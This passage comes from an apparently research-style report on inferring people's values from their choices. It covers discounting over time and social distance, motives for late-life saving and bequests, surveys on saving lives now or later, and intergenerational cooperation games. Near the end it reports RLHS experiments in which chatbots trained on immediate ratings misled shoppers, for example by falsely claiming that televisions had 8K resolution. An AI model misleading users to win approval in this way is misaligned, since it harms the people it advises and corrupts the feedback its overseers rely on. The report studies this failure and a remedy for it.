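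Psychologists use the term social discounting for describing concern that varies with closeness by a discount rate over social distance. Bryan Jones and Howard Rachlin proposed in 2006 that social discounting follows the same curve as hyperbolic discounting. This makes λ equal to 1/(1+sN) for the Nth closest person in someone's life, where s sets how quickly concern fades.

*Future Altruism* (Yi, Charlton and colleagues, 2010) combined delay and social distance by adding the same delay to both people's rewards. A fall in s could explain why such a delay made Osiński and Karbowski's students more generous, especially to socially distant people. As a hypothetical example, suppose the delay halves s from 0.05 to 0.025. The weight on the 10th closest person then rises by 20 percent, from 0.67 to 0.80, while the weight on the 50th rises by 56 percent, from 0.29 to 0.44.

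This weakens the counting argument's assumption that changing a date gives the observer a second environment in which the person has the same motives. If the date also affects how close she feels to the recipient, r does not cancel, and the extra equations introduce extra unknowns.

### Repeated games

In a repeated game, an experimenter can change how much the future is worth to players by changing the chance of another round, without moving any payment to another day. Suppose the partner in the earlier prisoner's dilemma plays grim trigger and the rounds are minutes apart, so that players discount later rounds only because they may not happen. If the chance of another round is 75 percent, even a player with λ = 0 will cooperate. If it is 25 percent, a player will cooperate only if her λ is at least 0.43 (own calculation). Altruism should therefore affect cooperation in games that are likely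 to end soon, but it can be hard to detect in longer games, where self-interest can be reason enough to cooperate.

Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand found this pattern in 2014, so an observer who wants to measure λ should choose games in which a selfish person would defect. But the experimenter sets the discount factor in these games, so it is not evidence of how the players value next year.

If people use a single discount function, delaying all the payments in a game should not change how much they cooperate. Islam's collection includes a 2019 study by Kim in which 226 Americans played a prisoner's dilemma for money that they received either immediately or 30 days later. They cooperated more when payment was delayed, by 0.41 standard deviations. The cooperators may have been less tempted by money they couldn't yet spend, or may have expected their partners to be less tempted. Kölle and Lauer's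 public goods game also suggests that beliefs matter. When they delayed only the benefits of contributing, people were impatient, but they also expected less cooperation from each other and were less willing to match it. Restoring contributions would have required compensating people as if they discounted at about 50 percent, a much higher rate than most studies of individual choice find. An observer who treated that figure as pure time preference would greatly overstate their impatience.

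### What a single γ gets wrong

The evidence does not support using one discount function for both oneself and others. Kölle and Wenner measured different levels of present bias for payoffs to oneself and payoffs to others, and in several of the other experiments, delaying both payoffs changed how generous people were. Giving each person two fixed discount functions would help account for the difference in present bias, but it wouldn't explain why delay makes people more generous in some settings and less generous in others.

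The errors can be large over long delays. Suppose Irene discounts her own rewards with a γ of 0.8 a year, has a λ of 0.5 and doesn't discount other people's rewards at all (own example). An observer who assumes that one γ applies to both kinds of reward will reach different conclusions depending on which of her choices were recorded.

| Choices in the record | Inferred γ | Inferred λ | Resulting error |
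|---|---|---|---|
| Her savings, and gifts that arrive now | 0.80 | 0.50 | Gifts arriving in 10 years get a weight of 0.05, not 0.50 |
| Her savings, and gifts that arrive in 10 years | 0.80 | 4.66 | She seems to value others almost five times as much as herself |
| Gifts that arrive now and in 10 years | 1.00 | 0.50 | Her own rewards in 10 years get a weight of 1, not 0.11 |

A system acting on the top row would neglect causes Irene cares about, while one acting on the bottom row would lock away money she would much rather spend now. Each model fits the choices in its record exactly, so the observer would find the error only by looking at the missing combination of date and beneficiary.

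### The smallest design that separates them

Four payoffs are enough to measure patience and altruism over one delay: something for the participant now, the same thing for her later, and the same two payoffs for another person. Choices reveal only relative weights, so the experimenter can set the weight on the participant's own immediate payoff to 1 and find the other three weights with three comparisons. As in Petra's case, the experimenter can then use the weight on the other person's later payoff to test whether the participant has a single discount function.

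Kölle and Wenner used all six pairs that four payoffs can form, and the three extra pairs let them check whether the answers were consistent. They also varied the terms of each trade, so that taking on one task could remove between half a task and two tasks. This matters because people may prefer to spread work evenly for reasons unrelated to patience or altruism.

Using work also avoids a problem with money. A participant who will receive $20 next week can spend $20 from her bank account today, so the payment date may not be when she benefits. Kölle and Wenner required everyone to attend on both working dates and complete at least 10 tasks on each, so nobody could save a trip by doing all her work on one day. To distinguish present bias from exponential discounting, the experimenter has to ask about the same dates twice, once in advance and once when the earlier date arrives. Checking whether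 discounting is hyperbolic requires at least one more delay.

The other person has to be the same at both dates, or a difference in social distance could look like discounting. To remove reputation, neither this person nor the other participants should be able to find out who made the choice. The experimenter shouldn't be able to link it to a name either, because in Andreoni and Serra-Garcia's model, an audience of only the experimenter is enough to make people give more when they decide in advance.

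Even when a choice is completely private, the participant's wish to think well of herself may affect it. For discounting, asking her to choose between helping another person now and helping the same person later largely avoids this problem. Both options look about equally generous, so the effects of self-image and any warm glow from helping should mostly cancel. Measuring λ allows no such comparison, because she has to choose between herself and someone else, and one option will always look better.

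## What do saving and bequests show about separating motives?

An experimenter can decide who gains and when, but outside the laboratory a single choice often benefits several people at different times. The best-studied case is saving in old age. In the simplest economic theory, people save while they work and spend the money once they retire. Many retirees instead spend their wealth slowly, and Ameriks, Briggs and colleagues (2015) cite evidence in *Long-Term-Care Utility and Late-in-Life Saving* that the richest fifth of older Americans keep getting richer until age 85.

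Older people may keep their savings because they want to leave money to their children (a bequest motive) or because they fear needing expensive care (a precautionary motive). Lockwood (2018), in *Incidental Bequests and the Choice to Self-Insure Late-Life Risks*, reports that more than half of 50-year-old Americans will live in a nursing home before they die, and that a year there cost about $84,000 in 2010. Medicaid, the public programme for people with little money, generally pays only after they have used up their own.

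### Why savings alone fit several motives

Suppose Agnes is 65 and divides 100 units between spending now and savings for when she is 85 (own example). At 85 there is an even chance that she will need care and spend all her savings on it. Otherwise she will die suddenly and leave them all to her son. If she spends c and saves s, her total reward is

ln(c) + γ²⁰[½N ln(s) + ½H ln(s)]

where N is how much she values money for nursing care and H how much she values money for her heir. The best plan has s/c = γ²⁰(N + H)/2, so her savings depend only on this combination of the three unknowns. The table gives three sets of values that make her save the same amount. Its last two columns show other choices that would help to tell them apart.

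| Agnes's motives | N | H | γ | Saves | Spends on care insurance | Divides 100 units in her last year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of needing care | 2 | 0 | 1 | 50 | 50 | All for care |
| Wish to leave a bequest | 0 | 2 | 1 | 50 | 0 | All for her son |
| Both, but less patient | 2 | 2 | 0.966 | 50 | 0 | 50 for each |

What finally happens to the money doesn't show why it was saved either. Even if Agnes saves only because she fears needing care, there is an even chance that her son will inherit 50 units. Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues (2007) point out in *The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living?* that spending on care can be just as unintended. A mother who would happily use Medicaid but has saved for her son is too rich to qualify, so she has to pay for care with his inheritance.

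They illustrate the problem with a 65-year-old woman who has $80,000 and an income of $25,000. If she spends only $12,000 a year, she could have a strong bequest motive and little fear of Medicaid, or a weak bequest motive and a strong fear of Medicaid. Both explain her spending equally well. The spending of a woman with $475,000 is easier to interpret because she is unlikely ever to need Medicaid, so in their model only a bequest motive can explain very low spending. These calculations fix γ at about 0.95, and letting it vary would add more explanations.

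### The standard model

Economists usually describe these motives with three reward functions, one for each situation in which a person might use her money. The version in the 2015 paper, in this report's notation, is:

- when healthy: c^(1−σ)/(1−σ)
- when in need of care: θₙ^(−σ) (c + κₙ)^(1−σ)/(1−σ)
- from leaving a bequest b: θₕ^(−σ) (b + κₕ)^(1−σ)/(1−σ)

Here c is a year's spending, and σ sets how quickly the value of extra money falls as spending rises. A person chooses her spending each year to maximise the expected total, discounted by γ, given her chances of falling ill and dying.

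θₕ sets the strength of the bequest motive. Because its exponent is negative, a lower θₕ makes each dollar left to heirs more valuable. A positive κₕ makes bequests a luxury, which people buy only after meeting their own needs. To see how, compare the value of one more dollar in each use. It is c^(−σ) for her own spending when healthy and [θₕ(b + κₕ)]^(−σ) for a bequest. If she is healthy and has a year to live, she leaves nothing until her own spending reaches θₕκₕ. She then divides each further dollar so that the two values stay equal, which gives her heirs a share of 1/(1 + θₕ).

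The parameters for care, θₙ and κₙ, work the same way, except that κₙ can be negative. Care is then a necessity, and she has to spend at least −κₙ on it before putting money toward anything else that year.

### Questions that isolate one motive

The 2007 paper (final version 2011) adds what it calls strategic survey questions, which describe hypothetical situations where only the motives of interest can affect people's choices. In one, respondents imagined winning $100,000 and dividing it between two locked boxes. Money in the first could pay only for private long-term care, while money in the second would go to their heirs when they died, and they could not tell the heirs about it.

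Another question asked respondents to imagine that they were 85, needed care and had exactly one year to live. They could use Medicaid and leave all of their $200,000 as a bequest, or pay $50,000 for private care and leave $150,000. Eighty-three percent chose private care. The median amount respondents said they would give up to avoid Medicaid was $50,000 of the $200,000.

An observer can infer from low spending that a person's combined motives for saving are strong, and from the answers which motive is stronger. Ameriks and colleagues give the example of a 65-year-old woman with $230,000 and an income of $40,000. If she spends $22,000 a year and would give up 30 percent of the $200,000, only one combination of the two motives fits.

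The estimates come from 268 single people among the survey's 938 usable respondents. The estimates suggest that strong bequest motives are common well into the middle class. Many people also dislike Medicaid intensely, though a substantial minority hardly mind it. People without children disliked it more. This could explain why retirees with and without children spend their wealth at similar rates, which economists had taken as evidence against bequest motives.

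These estimates depend on the assumed γ. The researchers left out 104 single respondents who spent more than the model predicted even with both motives removed. These people may have spent more because they were less patient than the model assumed.

### A larger survey of richer people

The 2015 paper, which Ameriks and colleagues revised in 2018, uses 1,241 single clients of the investment company Vanguard. All were at least 55, and their median financial wealth was $527,600. One question asked them to imagine being 80, with a 25 percent chance of needing help with everyday activities such as washing and dressing for the whole of the next year. They had $100,000 to divide between two plans:

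- Plan C paid $4 for every dollar in it, but only if they needed help.
- Plan D paid $1 for every dollar in it, but only if they didn't.

People could not save or give away what was left at the end of the year, and there was no public care. Most put between $30,000 and $50,000 into Plan C, which gave them $120,000 to $200,000 if they needed help and $50,000 to $70,000 if they didn't.

In a second question, respondents imagined that they had one year to live and would need help throughout it. They divided $100,000 between their own care and a bequest, then did the same with $150,000 and $200,000. Many kept almost all of the $100,000 for care, and many left no bequest even with $200,000.

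Ameriks and colleagues estimated the model from wealth and answers together, and then from each alone. The table gives their results, with κ in thousands of dollars and standard errors in brackets. We calculated the last column, which shows how much of the $100,000 in the second question would go to care under each set of estimates.

| Data | σ | θₙ | κₙ | θₕ | κₕ | For care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
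| Both | 5.27 (0.05) | 0.67 (0.37) | −37.4 (0.2) | 1.09 (0.25) | 7.8 (0.5) | $81,000 |
| Wealth | 4.41 (3.85) | 0.51 (8.86) | −53.1 (4.8) | 1.17 (1.07) | 14.1 (7.3) | $96,000 |
| Answers | 3.56 (0.03) | 1.77 (0.18) | −64.0 (1.3) | 1.61 (0.14) | 0.3 (1.7) | $81,000 |

The middle row shows that wealth alone reveals little. The standard error of θₙ is 17 times the estimate, and adding the answers reduces it to about half. In all three rows, care is a necessity and bequests are a lower priority. But the answers don't fully match people's savings. The model fitted only to the answers predicts too much wealth for poorer respondents and too little for richer ones.

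With the joint estimates, the average simulated bequest is $505,000. It falls to $336,000 if people get no reward from leaving money, so about two-thirds would reach their heirs anyway. It falls to $302,000 if people instead value spending while in care no more than ordinary spending. The two effects overlap because a person who wants to leave a bequest loses less by saving for care that she turns out not to need.

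### What insurance choices add

Lockwood uses this overlap to separate the motives without hypothetical questions. Someone who pays for care from her own savings has to keep a large reserve. If she never needs care and doesn't value bequests, the reserve is wasted, so she would gain a lot from an insurance policy that let her spend more. If she wants her children to have the money, she minds leaving it unspent much less. Insurance would also protect their inheritance from care bills, but this matters little unless she is very averse to uncertainty about its size.

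In Agnes's case, suppose each unit of savings she spends on insurance pays 2 units if she needs care and nothing otherwise. If she values only care, she spends all 50 units on insurance. If she values care and her son equally, leaving the money in savings already gives each the right amount, so she buys no insurance. Real policies are worse value than this, because they pay out an average of 82 cents for each dollar of premiums and people who buy them also lose some of the help Medicaid would have given.

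Lockwood studied 3,386 single American retirees using data from 1998 to 2008. Among those in their seventies at the start, 5.6 percent had long-term care insurance, and the share was only 12.5 percent in the richest quarter. When he fitted a model without a bequest motive to the median retiree's wealth, it predicted that 40 percent would be insured. The table gives his estimates from the wealth and insurance data together.

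| | Bequest motive, γ estimated | Bequest motive, γ fixed | No bequest motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.84 | 0.975 | 0.95 |
| σ | 4.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Own spending at which bequests begin | $17,100 | $24,800 | – |
| Heirs' share of each further dollar | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Predicted to have insurance | 4.3% | 6.2% | 15.3% |

The bequest motive changes little between the first two columns, although patience changes a lot. A reward 20 years away has a weight of 0.03 at γ = 0.84 and 0.60 at γ = 0.975. Lockwood explains that patience, risk aversion and a dislike of public care each push saving and insurance in the same direction, so a change in one can largely offset a change in another. A bequest motive is much easier to identify because it raises saving but lowers insurance. The estimate of 0.84 has a standard error of 0.02, but it shifts when the model's other assumptions change.

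He also calculates what insurance is worth to a healthy 67-year-old woman with $200,000 and an income of $20,000. With the bequest motive he estimates, she would need to be paid about $7,400 to take out a typical policy. A woman who saved like real retirees but did not care about leaving a bequest would pay up to $97,700 for the chance to buy one.

### Why the estimates disagree

Both teams use essentially the same formula for bequests, so we can compare their results directly. A healthy person with $200,000 and one year to live would leave about $176,000 under Lockwood's main estimates and $92,000 under the joint estimates of Ameriks and colleagues. With $20,000, she would leave about $2,800 under Lockwood's estimates and $5,500 under those of Ameriks and colleagues (own calculations). One bequest motive can therefore be stronger than another among the rich but weaker among the poor. This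 may be why Lockwood describes his as weaker than the one in the 2011 version of *The Joy of Giving*, while the revised 2015 paper describes Lockwood's as the stronger.

Lockwood's retirees are much poorer than Vanguard's clients, but the main disagreement is about care. Lockwood treats the cost of care largely as a bill that a person has to pay. In the other model, people who need care also want to spend more on comfort and quality, and this desire explains much of the saving that Lockwood attributes to bequests.

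Each model has trouble explaining the other's evidence. Similar preferences from an earlier version of Lockwood's work reproduce the wealth of Vanguard's clients fairly well, but predict much larger bequests in the last-year question than people said they would leave. Conversely, people who valued care as highly as the survey suggests should be eager to insure against needing it. Ameriks and colleagues reply that the policies on sale are poor, and cite their own related work, which finds substantial unmet demand for better ones.

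The 2007 paper lists reasons to distrust insurers, such as disputed claims and the risk that the company will no longer exist when the customer needs care. If retirees share this distrust, their refusal to buy insurance is partly a judgement about the insurer. Lockwood's method assumes that retirees see the policies roughly as his model describes them. This assumption serves the same purpose as an exclusion restriction, and his data on saving and insurance can't fully test it. An observer could test it by offering the same people a simple policy from an insurer they trust.

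### Can we trust hypothetical answers?

People may not know what they would do with a year to live, and they lose nothing by answering carelessly. To guard against this, the researchers ran a full pilot survey and removed 147 of 1,085 respondents, some for answering too quickly and others for giving implausible figures (Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues, 2010, *Internet Appendix for “The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living?”*). In the later survey, respondents had to answer questions about the rules before making their choices, and the great majority got almost all of them right.

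The answers also form a sensible pattern. In the locked-box question, people with children assigned an average of 51.5 percent of the money to care, while people without children assigned 68.5 percent. Those who had chosen Medicaid in the end-of-life question would give up a median of $10,000 to avoid it, compared with $50,000 for the others. But people can answer carefully and consistently and still be wrong about themselves. Respondents also read in the end-of-life question that Medicaid care was worse on average, which may have encouraged them to reject it.

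A better test would compare the survey answers with what the same people later did. The appendix mentions that Vanguard used the survey in designing a family of retirement funds, which attracted nearly $200 million in under three weeks. This is evidence of demand, but customers could use the funds to prepare for care or to leave a bequest, so their purchases don't show whether the survey separated the two motives correctly.

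### Is a bequest altruism?

A parent may leave money to her children as payment for looking after her. Such a parent might avoid care insurance because it would give her children less reason to help. She would then save a lot and insure little, which is the pattern Lockwood attributes to valuing bequests.

Some evidence goes against this explanation. Once Lockwood takes account of wealth, people with and without children are about equally likely to have insurance, whereas an exchange with children should reduce insurance only among parents. Richer people, who have the strongest bequest motives in his model, also rely less on unpaid care. The locked boxes provide a cleaner test because respondents could not tell their heirs about the money, so they couldn't use it to buy help. Parents still put almost half of the $100,000 into the inheritance box on average.

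Even so, θₕ is a weight on a form of warm glow rather than on altruism, because the reward from a bequest depends on how much the parent leaves and not on how much good it does. Altruistic parents like those in Barro's model should leave less to children who become richer. The 2007 paper cites a study of gifts during parents' lifetimes that found no such adjustment. To estimate λ, an observer would have to vary how much the heirs need the money, just as the benefit from a tomato varied between Clara's two partners.

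### What an IRL system could do with this

If an assistant has only Agnes's bank statements, getting more of them would let it measure her savings more precisely, but all three sets of motives would still fit. The last-year question helps because γ doesn't affect choices in a last period. Insurance helps because it gives her a new action, moving money from one possible future to another, which she would take under some of her possible reward functions but not others.

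Which question to ask depends on what the assistant already knows. If Agnes had modest savings, asking how much she dislikes Medicaid could help a great deal in predicting how much she will save, but it would help little if she were rich enough never to need Medicaid.

Agnes's answer to the last-year question gives only the ratio of N to H, which isn't enough to determine her patience. If N, H and γ were all 1, she would still save 50 units and divide the last 100 equally. A question like the one about Plans C and D would help, because it compares money for care with money for ordinary spending in the same year. If her answer showed that N was 2, her savings would imply a γ of 0.966.

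This last step has not worked well in practice. The survey questions contain no information about γ, so Ameriks and colleagues set it to 0.97. They report that estimating γ from wealth data instead usually gives a value close to 1, because a high value helps the model explain the fortunes of the richest savers. Their main conclusions about care hardly change for values up to 0.999. Lockwood's conclusion that bequests matter holds at both of his values of γ. We therefore learn more from both methods about why people save than about how patient they are.

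## Can choices observed over years reveal values about centuries?

The retirees in Lockwood's data were planning for a few more decades, and even the strategic survey questions about the last year of life concerned only the person and her heirs. Few recorded choices affect anyone living a century from now. To learn how much a person cares about people that far in the future, an observer usually has to extrapolate from a pattern found over years, and the extrapolation can be wrong even if every measurement behind it is correct.

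### Two curves through the same points

Suppose an observer has measured Ruth's concern for strangers without any error (own example). In her decisions, a unit for a stranger now has a weight of 0.5 relative to a unit for herself, and a unit for a stranger in ten years has a weight of 0.25. Exponential discounting with γ = 0.933 fits both figures, and so does hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.1:

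0.5 × 0.933¹⁰ = 0.25 and 0.5/(1 + 0.1 × 10) = 0.25

| Years until the benefit | Exponential weight | Hyperbolic weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.354 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 0.045 |
| 200 | 0.0000005 | 0.024 |

The hyperbolic weight is 93 times the exponential one at 100 years and about 50,000 times at 200 years. Suppose Ruth could give up 1 unit to provide 100 units for people living a century from now. The gift is worth 4.5 units to her on the hyperbolic curve and 0.05 on the exponential one, so a system acting for her would make it or refuse it depending on which curve its designers had picked.

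More measurements within the ten years would help only slowly. If Ruth chose between 1 unit for herself and 3 units for strangers in five years, with β = 1, she would give 50 percent of the time under hyperbolic discounting and 51.5 percent under exponential discounting. That gap would reach two standard errors only after about 4,400 choices. With a delay of 20 years, about 260 choices between 1 unit for herself and 6 for strangers would be enough. But a good fit at 20 years doesn't establish the curve at 100. Ruth might give everyone born after her death the same weight, or no weight at all, and her choices about the next two decades would be the same either way.

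### Short records of long plans

Real records also rarely follow one person for long. Steinhardt and Evans point out in a blog post on misspecification in IRL that internet companies mostly hold short snapshots of many people. If two people act differently on the same day, they may have different plans or be at different stages of the same plan, and we can't tell which from a snapshot of each. Even companies that follow someone for years see only what she does online. They may record that a student read her course notes every night, but not that she passed the exam and got an internship because of it.

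A long record can mislead too. In one of their examples, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she simply enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 percent of her behaviour correctly. A model that includes the goal could reach 100 percent, but a few small errors elsewhere would bring it below 99, and a program that selects models by accuracy would then choose the wrong one. The risk grows with the time horizon. If one in a thousand of Ruth's choices concerns future generations, a model that is badly wrong about those generations can still be right 99.9 percent of the time.

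Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to expect the better model to predict the details of behaviour more accurately, since a person who studies for a goal studies differently from one who does it for fun. But they are wary of relying on this. In language modelling, they note, simple models that treated text as a chain of words long predicted the next word better than models built on grammatical structure, although linguists had good reasons to expect the opposite. They suggest concentrating on the predictions most closely tied to the reward function, which for Ruth would be her few choices about distant people.

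They also simulated a woman, Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work and does it only on the last day. After six days of observation, a model in which she acts optimally apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to the false conclusion that she doesn't care about the work. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns that conclusion a high probability.

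Shah, who included the post in his series on value learning, writes in an introductory note that the lack of long-term data on each person would not be a problem if we had the entire human policy. A policy specifies what the person would do in every state, including those they never reach. For the woman with the boring task, it would include what she does if someone cancels the goal on day 50. She would carry on only if she enjoyed the task.

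Shah is right about this problem, but nobody can observe a full policy by watching someone live. Most states never occur, and those that do may occur only once, so the record shows one action but not how likely the person was to choose it. For distant generations, the policy would have to include whether Ruth would pay for seawalls that last 50, 100 or 200 years, at every price and every level of confidence that they will hold. An observer can ask her about a sample of these choices, but most will be hypothetical. She will also never see how any of them turned out, so she cannot discover that she misjudged what she wanted.

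A perfect simulation of Ruth, of the kind Shah imagined for ambitious value learning, could supply the remaining choices. The observer could then read off her weight on people 100 years away without needing a curve. To split that weight into λ and a discount, the observer would still need the missing combinations of delay and beneficiary. The observer might get one of them by making the simulated Ruth believe that she will live for 300 years, but her choices would then probably not show what the real Ruth cares about.

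### Lives now or lives later

The easiest substitute for a long record of choices is to ask people what they would choose. *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) reported telephone surveys of about 3,000 American households. A typical question described two pollution-control programmes that cost the same and said the government could afford only one. Programme A would save 100 lives now, and Programme B would save 200 lives in 25 years. A second question made the rejected programme more attractive, usually by changing the number of lives saved.

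The median answers are a real counterpart to Ruth's two curves. The table compares how many lives saved later counted as equal to one saved today with the predictions of two curves fitted only to the five-year answer (own calculation).

| Delay in years | Median answer | Exponential prediction | Hyperbolic prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| 25 | 6 | 67 | 7.6 |
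| 50 | 11 | 4,400 | 14 |
| 100 | 45 | 20 million | 27 |

Exponential discounting fits these answers very badly. A hyperbola fits better, though it predicts too much discounting up to 50 years and too little at 100. Cropper and colleagues had the same problem with other curves. When they assumed that the discount rate falls in a straight line, it reached zero after about 12 years if fitted to the answers for 5 and 10 years, but after 122 years if fitted to the answers for 25 and 100 years.

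Different people answered about different delays, and the samples came from different places, so the table doesn't show how any one person discounts. But a mixture of exponential discounters wouldn't explain the pattern, because in comparable samples their median rate would be the same at every delay. The observed median fell from 16.8 percent a year at 5 years to 3.8 percent at 100. Respondents also disagreed strongly. Given a choice between saving 100 lives today and 7,000 in a century, 47 percent chose the 100, while at each delay about 10 percent preferred the later programme even when it saved fewer lives.

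The respondents' explanations suggest that the figure of 1/45 in the last row reflects beliefs about what the programmes would achieve, as well as the weight given to people living a century from now. Among those who chose the present programme at both 50 and 25 years, 31 percent said that technological progress would provide other ways to save people in the future, and 15 percent said that the future was uncertain. A person who thinks that medicine will save 60 percent of the 200 future victims anyway expects Programme B to save only 80 extra lives, and would choose A even if she cared about everyone equally (own example).

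Self-interest may also have affected the answers. Forty percent of people in the national survey said they had considered how the programmes would affect them or their families, though they were not significantly more likely to choose the present programme. Parents with children at home had a discount rate about 1.5 percentage points higher for delays of 25 years or more, perhaps because they wanted to protect their children while they were young. *Valuing future life and future lives* (Frederick, 2006) separates motives that such answers can combine. Someone may discount a future outcome because it will do less good or because the good comes later, and the good may go to her or to other people alive at the time.

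Three years earlier, Shane Frederick had tested how much the form of the question matters. In *How to measure time preferences*, he compared seven ways of asking, including choices between programmes, ratings, and "matching", in which people state the number of later lives that would equal a given number now. His 401 respondents' answers varied widely with the method, and in many versions they showed no preference for the present generation. One possible reason is that a choice draws attention to the delay, because people are inclined to take whatever comes sooner, while matching makes them think about the numbers. Some versions also prompt people to think about uncertainty.

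This disagreement between methods is worse for an observer than ordinary noise because a larger sample doesn't reduce it. Asking a million people the choice question would give a very precise answer to that question, but wouldn't reveal that matching would have given a different one. Averaging the methods doesn't solve the problem either, since nobody knows which of them, if any, measures what people would want after considering everything relevant.

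In *Valuing Sequences of Lives Lost or Saved Over Time*, participants rated streams of lives saved or lost, and preferred to spread both over time. A fixed weight for each date can't produce that preference. If a life saved this year counts for more than one saved next year, saving ten this year must be better than saving five in each year.

More recent surveys often concern policies. *Do people favour policies that protect future generations* describes a British survey of nearly 10,000 people, who chose among three health policies and among three flood-protection policies that differed in how much they benefited different generations. Barnfield (2026), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, examines how citizens discount policies whose benefits come within their lifetimes or after them. We should most expect a curve fitted to shorter delays to fail at the end of a person's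 life, because her own interest in the benefits stops there. Comparing age groups can test for this self-interest, since a benefit in 40 years is within the expected lifetime of most 25-year-olds but few 75-year-olds. If support depends more on respondents' remaining years than on the date, part of the apparent discounting is self-interest.

Cropper and colleagues found higher discount rates among older people. *Older people may place less moral value on the far future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests something similar. Its author also held in-depth conversations with four strangers, too few to generalise from, and got the impression that 100 years feels much closer than 500 because people can imagine their grandchildren being alive then. If that is common, concern may drop sharply after the grandchildren's generation, and an observer could not predict the drop from data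 on the next 50 years.

### Generations in a game

People give up nothing when they answer a survey. To study choices with real money, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the future*, built a game in which each generation is a new group of five people. The group shares a pool of 100 units, and each member can take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next group; otherwise, all later groups get nothing. After each group, there is an 80 percent chance that another will follow. The participants were Americans recruited online, who could earn up to a dollar on top of a 50-cent fee.

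When members decided individually, 68 percent took no more than their fair share of 10 units. Yet only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second group were still full, and none were full by the time they reached a fourth group. The researchers then had each group vote, with everyone receiving the median of the five proposals. All 20 pools survived until their games ended, and the share of people who proposed 10 units or fewer rose to 88 percent.

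Much of this difference could arise without any change in how people feel about the future. Suppose 68 percent of people take 10 units, the rest take 20, and people are randomly assigned to groups of five (own example). If they decide individually, the pool survives only when all five take 10, which happens 15 percent of the time. If they vote, three are enough, and the pool survives 81 percent of the time. An observer who inferred λ from the state of the pool would conclude that the voters cared far more about later groups, although both sets of people came from the same population.

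Individual choices are also hard to interpret because they depend on what a player expects others to do. If she is sure that taking 10 units instead of 20 will save the pool, and expects all later groups to take exactly 50, her sacrifice of 10 units gives them 200 on average, so she should hold back if her λ is at least 0.05. But if she expects her own group to empty the pool anyway, holding back helps nobody, and she should take 20 even if she cares about others as much as herself. Voting removes much of the worry about what the rest of the group will take. It was much less effective when Hauser and colleagues let two of the five members ignore the vote. In simulations based on the participants' decisions, 1.5 percent of pools lasted 15 generations under this partial vote, compared with 84 percent when the vote bound everyone.

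In a post on the blog Practical Ethics, the team left open whether voting had made more people feel responsible for the future or had given confidence to those who already did. Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, examined how voting works using a similar game with a limit of 40 units. Groups refilled the pool 16.7 percent of the time without voting and 87.5 percent with it. The researchers then calculated what would have happened if the median of the decisions made without voting had applied to everyone. In their simulations, this raised the refill rate from 19 to 33 percent, while real voting raised it to 90. So most of the gain came from people choosing differently when they knew that the result would bind the others. When players knew only that the limit lay between 30 and 50, the median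 rule alone accounted for about two-thirds of the gain.

These games show that many people will give up money for strangers who come after them and can never repay them. They contain almost no information about values over a century, because the "future generations" were living users of the same website, and the 80 percent was the chance that they would play at all. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that ending the game at random may not capture the psychology of discounting, and that real descendants will be our relatives, will probably be richer and may have better technology. The game comes closer to measuring λ for living strangers, mixed with beliefs about other players, than to measuring how λ changes over 100 years.

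### Rating advice after the outcome

Another way to lengthen the horizon is to let people judge a decision after they know its consequences. Language models offer a test case. Developers commonly train them by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. The raters usually judge an answer as soon as they read it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this rewards a model for raising people's expectations, whether or not things turn out well. In their alternative, a second model simulates what the user does next and what results, and the rater sees this before giving feedback.

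The experiments used chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and course choices. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features of three products and the user could not. A larger language model acted as the user and rater during training. When chatbots were trained on immediate feedback, their ratings rose during training while the real value of their advice fell. One of them claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, when none of the three did. The version trained on simulated outcomes truthfully told the customer that none had it.

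Two hundred people then tried the shopping chatbots. The experimenters gave each person a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and let them question the chatbot and decide whether to buy. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers could then return the product. "Utility" was −1 for an unsuitable purchase and 0 for no purchase. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

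| Training | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Utility | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first column alone gives no reason to prefer the second chatbot. This is good evidence that judgements made too early can reward the wrong behaviour, and that simulating the consequences can correct this. The simulation doesn't have to be perfect, because the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating as long as the forecast doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the user.

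But the "long run" in this experiment was a few minutes, and the experimenters chose the participants' values for them. Each participant's task was to get a suitable product at a low price, and nobody else's welfare was at stake. Extending the method to centuries would require forecasts that nobody can check, and even unintentional errors in them could lead raters to approve harmful plans. Liang and colleagues expect long, many-stage processes to need more adaptive simulations.

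Even a perfect forecast would not show whose welfare the rater counts. Suppose a rater sees that a seawall cost her 10 units and saved people 100 units a century later, and she considers the two equally important (own example). Her weight on those people is 0.1, which could reflect weak concern, impatience or both, as in Petra's case. If she judges the whole history as though it were already over, she may not discount at all, and her rating would then be little evidence of how she would weigh the same delay in advance. The rating also still comes from a person living now, not from the people the seawall protects.

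### Following a person's reasons

All these substitutes give an observer more choices or judgements to fit. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) proposes using the connections between a person's values instead. People care about far more than they can ever demonstrate. He has never had to run from a scorpion in his bedroom, yet anyone can tell that he wouldn't want one there, because it would threaten things he obviously cares about, such as his health.

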